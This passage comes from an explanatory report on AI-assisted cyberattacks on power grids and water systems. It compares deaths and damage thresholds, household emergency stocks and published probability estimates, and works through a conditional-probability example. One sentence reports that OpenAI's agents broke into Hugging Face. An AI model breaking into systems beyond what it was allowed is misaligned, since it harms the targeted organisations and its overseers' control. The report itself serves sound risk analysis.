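The Texas blackout would easily have passed California's threshold if an AI model had contributed to it. It killed too few people to meet OpenAI's threshold for deaths. A common estimate of the damage is $130 billion, but others are $195 billion or more, so it may have met OpenAI's threshold for financial damage. Hurricane Maria killed enough people to pass OpenAI's threshold for deaths, and *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* puts the damage at about $100 billion.

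Van der Merwe's scenario would probably pass OpenAI's threshold for deaths before its threshold for economic damage. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so 7,000 to 17,000 deaths would equal about $90 billion to $220 billion. If his $100 billion figure covers only economic losses, adding the deaths could double or triple it. Developers may therefore underestimate how serious blackouts are if they judge them by economic damage alone.

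None of this comes close to threatening civilisation. The 10 million deaths in the book's definition are almost 600 times the high estimate of 17,000. Puerto Rico lost about one person in a thousand after Hurricane Maria and still had a government, hospitals and shops, partly because the rest of the United States could send help.

A disaster like that would become a collapse only if the outage covered most of the world's large economies at once, so that no unaffected country could supply much food, fuel or equipment. It would also have to last for months, which would probably require destroying large transformers faster than factories could replace them. Food distribution would then have to break down, and governments would have to fail to ration the remaining food.

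These failures would make one another more likely. Without electricity there would be little new diesel, which repair crews need to reach the broken equipment. This is the best argument for taking the extreme case seriously. But starting such a chain of failures would take far more than the attacks of 2026, and each week of partial repairs would make the next failure less likely.

### Aid, repair and household stocks

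Partial repairs save lives early because engineers can restore hospitals, waterworks and nursing homes first. If a utility can supply each district for only a few hours a day, people can still charge medical batteries, warm their homes and fill containers with water. Partial repairs might therefore reduce the total person-hours without power by only a quarter but reduce deaths by much more.

Household stocks of food and water help people last until repairs or aid arrive. Official advice mostly covers short emergencies. The European Union advised its citizens in 2025 to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, as Fortune's *The European Union just issued a dire warning* (2025) reported. Britain recommends three days of food and nine litres of bottled water, according to the American opinion site PJ Media. At three litres a day, the water would last one person three days.

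Tom's Guide reported that Stuhlmüller's two-week supply consists of 14 gallons of water per person, shelf-stable food, and enough cash for several weeks of expenses. He also suggests a battery and solar panel for about $1,250, or a larger system with a generator for about $5,000.

Three days of supplies would have lasted most households through the blackouts in New York, Spain and Texas. Two weeks of supplies would more than cover van der Merwe's scenario, and storing the extra food and water is cheap for anyone who has the room. Fewer people would then need help in the first days, so crews could concentrate on those in most danger.

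But most of the people who died in Texas died of cold or existing illness, which food and water would not have prevented. Those at greatest risk need a warm or cool place to go, spare medicine, and backup power for any equipment that keeps them alive. A generator can supply that power, but the carbon monoxide it produces can kill, so the US emergency agency FEMA advises running one only outdoors, at least 20 feet from doors and windows.

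## What probabilities have been published, and what they mean

The value of storing two weeks of supplies depends partly on how likely a long outage is. Published estimates range from one in three within a year to well under 1 per cent a year, but they concern very different events.

Some of the best-known warnings include no probability. Amodei and Stuhlmüller said what could happen within about a year, and Gartner said what would happen by 2028. A year without an attack does not disprove a claim that one *could* have happened.

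### Bridgewater's one in three

On 13 November 2026, Attar and Habib wrote that Bridgewater, their hedge fund, was managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. Such an attack need not cut off any essential service. Hackers who stopped a country's banks from making payments for a week might destabilise its economy without interrupting its electricity or water supply.

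The fund's record of cyber incidents, adjusted for delays in reporting, shows a steep rise in the number of incidents and in the share attributed to AI. This is good evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but weaker evidence about how bad the worst attack will be, because hardly any past attacks have destabilised a whole economy.

Attar and Habib also said that an investor who waits for clear proof of damage to key infrastructure will be "too late in markets". If an investor would lose far more by ignoring a real attack than by preparing for a false alarm, they may sensibly act on a higher probability than their best guess. The fund could also profit if other investors adopted its view. But unlike most people who give warnings, it loses money if it is badly wrong.

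### Lloyd's one in 200

The 2015 blackout scenario from Lloyd's and Cambridge is often linked to a probability of one in 200. In the original wording, given in T&D World's *Insurance Study Uses U.S. Power Grid in Cyber Attack Scenario*, the scenario represents a class of events "well within the benchmark return period of 1:200 years".

The benchmark comes from Solvency II, the European Union's rules for insurers. Insurers must be able to survive a year so bad that they would expect only one like it in 200. One in 200 is therefore a regulator's threshold, not a probability researchers calculated by studying the grid. "Well within" suggests that Lloyd's thought such events were more likely than one in 200, but doesn't indicate how much more likely. The "class of events" is also broader than this blackout, which *Business Blackout* describes as "not likely to occur".

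The threshold is easy to mistake for a forecast. *This is how much a cybercrime blackout would cost the U.S* (Lorenzetti, 2015), for example, called it "an estimate of the likelihood". Lloyd's commercial interest in cyber insurance gives it a reason to publicise the risk, but it also has a reason to get the risk right, because its members would have to pay the claims.

No such blackout has happened since 2015, but that is weak evidence about whether the figure is right. If the probability had been exactly one in 200 every year, the chance of eleven years without one would have been 95 per cent.

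### Britain's official estimates

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) lists the most serious risks to the country and places the likelihood of each in one of five bands, from less than 0.2 per cent to more than 25 per cent. For accidents and natural hazards, officials use data, modelling and expert judgement to estimate the chance over five years. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intentions and abilities against the weaknesses of their targets, and look only two years ahead because these threats change faster.

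The Record, a security news site, reports that the register gives a 1 to 5 per cent chance of a failure of the national electricity transmission system. The UK government's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* describes the worst case that officials consider reasonable to plan for. In this scenario, set in winter, everyone without a backup generator loses power at once. Small areas get intermittent power back within hours, and full restoration takes up to seven days, although some critical services could take months to recover. The cause might be extreme weather, technical failures or a cyberattack, so the figure is not an estimate of the risk from AI.

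The government's estimate is also very uncertain. Few, a former cyber risk specialist at National Grid and the energy regulator Ofgem, points out in *Evidence to ESNZ Parliamentary Committee meeting of 3 June 2026* (Few, 2026) that the government's margin of error runs from 0.2 to 25 per cent. Few wants the government to adopt a more rigorous method of assessing attacks and has developed one himself, but this margin of error is the government's own.

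The 2025 register also gives "cyber attacks on infrastructure" a 5 to 25 per cent chance over two years. The UK government's *Cyber attack* page explains that this rating averages several scenarios, only one of which is an attack on the electricity system. The range is therefore not the chance that hackers will black out Britain. The page also notes that comparable blackouts abroad had natural causes.

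The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July, has new entries for water and digital services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a 5 to 25 per cent chance of a cyberattack that makes a water company lose control of its systems. Recovery could take months, and up to 200 people could die. The chance of a widespread digital outage like the CrowdStrike failure ranges from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent.

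The British government's terms for probability can mislead people who don't know the ranges they stand for. Officials call a chance of 5 to 25 per cent "highly unlikely", though many people would take precautions against a one-in-four chance of losing their water. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks attackers will "likely" use AI to exploit old technology across critical infrastructure by 2028. If the centre used the word in its official sense, it puts the chance at 55 to 75 per cent. But exploiting a weakness does not always cause an outage, as the Chinese intrusions into American utilities show.

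### Why the figures don't compare

Converting the estimates to annual probabilities removes one of the differences between them, the length of time they cover. It assumes the risk stays the same throughout each period, which is doubtful while AI is improving quickly.

| Event | Published chance | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Economically destabilising attack (Bridgewater, 2026) | 1 in 3 within a year | 33% |
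| Class of events that includes a severe American blackout (Lloyd's, 2015) | More than 1 in 200 a year | More than 0.5% |
| Failure of Britain's transmission system from any cause | 1–5% over five years | 0.2–1% |
| Cyberattack that disables a British water company's systems | 5–25% over two years | 2.5–13% |
| Widespread digital outage in Britain | 1% to more than 25% over five years | 0.2% to more than 5.6% |

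Bridgewater's one in three is about 67 times Lloyd's one in 200, but it covers any economically destabilising attack, which could hit banks, cloud providers or payment systems as well as the power grid. Both figures could be right if about one in every 67 such attacks were a blackout like the one Lloyd's described. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that Bridgewater considers a blackout 67 times as likely as Lloyd's did, or that the danger has grown 67-fold since 2015.

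The estimates also come from different stages in the development of AI. Lloyd's published its scenario years before anyone could use an AI agent to look for software flaws. Even recent judgements can quickly become outdated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, who broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". The organisers were unlikely to be playing down the danger, because the meeting was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. A year after the meeting, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

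### A worked example

Another way to think about the odds of a catastrophe is to give each of its seven conditions a probability. The percentages below are illustrative, not a forecast, and cover AI-assisted attacks on a country like the United States over one year. Each is the chance that at least one attack meets the condition, given that at least one attack has met all the conditions above it.

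| Condition | Chance, given those above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| There is a capable attacker | 95% | 95% |
| The attacker wants to cause an outage | 90% | 86% |
| The attacker gets access to the necessary computers | 95% | 81% |
| The service stops somewhere | 90% | 73% |
| The outage spreads to most of the country | 5% | 3.7% |
| It lasts for weeks | 10% | 0.37% |
| Large numbers of people die, or the economic damage is very large | 90% | 0.33% |

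On these numbers, the chance of a local outage is 73 per cent. The chance of a national outage lasting weeks is about one in 270, which is 200 times lower. Two people who disagree about how likely AI is to help attackers cut off essential services next year may therefore both be right, if one means a small town's water and the other means the whole country's electricity.

If the chance of the outage spreading were 20 per cent instead of 5, the chance of a catastrophe would rise fourfold, from 0.33 to about 1.3 per cent, while the chance of a local outage would stay the same. If the chance of spreading stayed at 5 per cent but attackers were certain to get access, the chance of a catastrophe would rise only to 0.35 per cent. So two people can agree about how easily hackers get into utilities and still disagree greatly about the chance of a catastrophe.

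**Linked conditions.** The conditions affect one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one separately. An outage that had already spread across most of the country would be more likely to last for weeks than a typical outage, because few unaffected repair crews would be left to help. An attacker who could cause it might also have enough hidden access to interfere with the repairs. If only 1 per cent of all outages lasted for weeks, using that figure in the table instead of 10 per cent would reduce the chance of a catastrophe to about one in 3,000, but the figure would mostly reflect small outages.

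A more capable AI model could raise these probabilities. If it raised the chance of a national spread to 20 per cent and the chance of the outage then lasting weeks to 30 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe would be almost 4 per cent, about twelve times the original figure.

Attacks can also be linked. Few warns that "one advanced attack may be followed by many more." Other attackers might copy a method that worked, or a state at war might use it repeatedly. A country could therefore go many years without a serious attack and then suffer several in a month, even if the average over decades was low.

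**Vivid scenarios.** A detailed story can feel more probable than a vague one, although each added detail makes it less probable. In the Lloyd's scenario, a group hires programmers, whose malicious software goes undetected for months. The group strikes in July, when an attack will cause the most disruption, and investigators never identify the culprits. An attack in July cannot be more likely than an attack at some point in the year. It is also a mistake to conclude that the danger is negligible because one scenario has a flaw, since an attacker might cause the same blackout in another way.

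Recent events can have a similar effect. Attar and Habib published their estimate the day after Microsoft's outage in November, and said such episodes deserved attention even when nobody was sure attackers were involved. That is sensible advice for an investor, but the outage is not evidence that attacks have become more likely, because Microsoft blamed a software bug.

### What should change the estimates

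Some events in the next year would change the odds of local outages much more than the odds of a national one. According to Computer Weekly, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, or about 40 a month. If that monthly figure doubled in 2027 and organisations reported incidents the same way, the chance of local outages would probably have risen too. That chance would also rise if attackers began to run whole attacks without human involvement, which Attar and Habib said was not yet widespread.

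The chance of local outages should fall if utilities take their equipment off the internet. A repeat of the spring 2026 search that found more than 5,000 exposed controllers would show whether the warnings had worked. The chance of outages should also fall if the Texas pilot of Project Watershed 250 succeeds, especially if other states then adopt the programme.

For a national outage, the most important evidence would concern spread and duration. The estimates should rise considerably if:

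- hackers kept dozens of utilities out of service for more than a week, despite attempts to run them by hand;
- an attack on one manufacturer or supplier cut off power or water in many places at once;
- AI agents could reliably get past active defenders and cause lasting damage in realistic tests;
- a state used hidden access to interfere with the restart of a grid.

These probabilities should fall if staff at large utilities repeatedly contained serious attacks within hours, or if realistic exercises showed that engineers could restart a grid while hackers tried to stop them. Britain plans to test its response to a sophisticated attack on its energy system by the end of 2026, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK unveils cyber strategy to protect energy infrastructure as threats intensify* (2026). A poor result would be a reason to expect longer outages, but it would be little evidence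 of whether anyone intends to attack.

A year without an economically destabilising attack should lower the estimates only a little. Suppose someone thinks Bridgewater's figure of one in three and a lower figure of one in 20 are equally likely to be right. If no such attack happens by November 2027, they should give Bridgewater's figure a 41 per cent chance of being right, down from 50. Their own estimate for the following year would fall from about 19 per cent to 17, if nothing else had changed.
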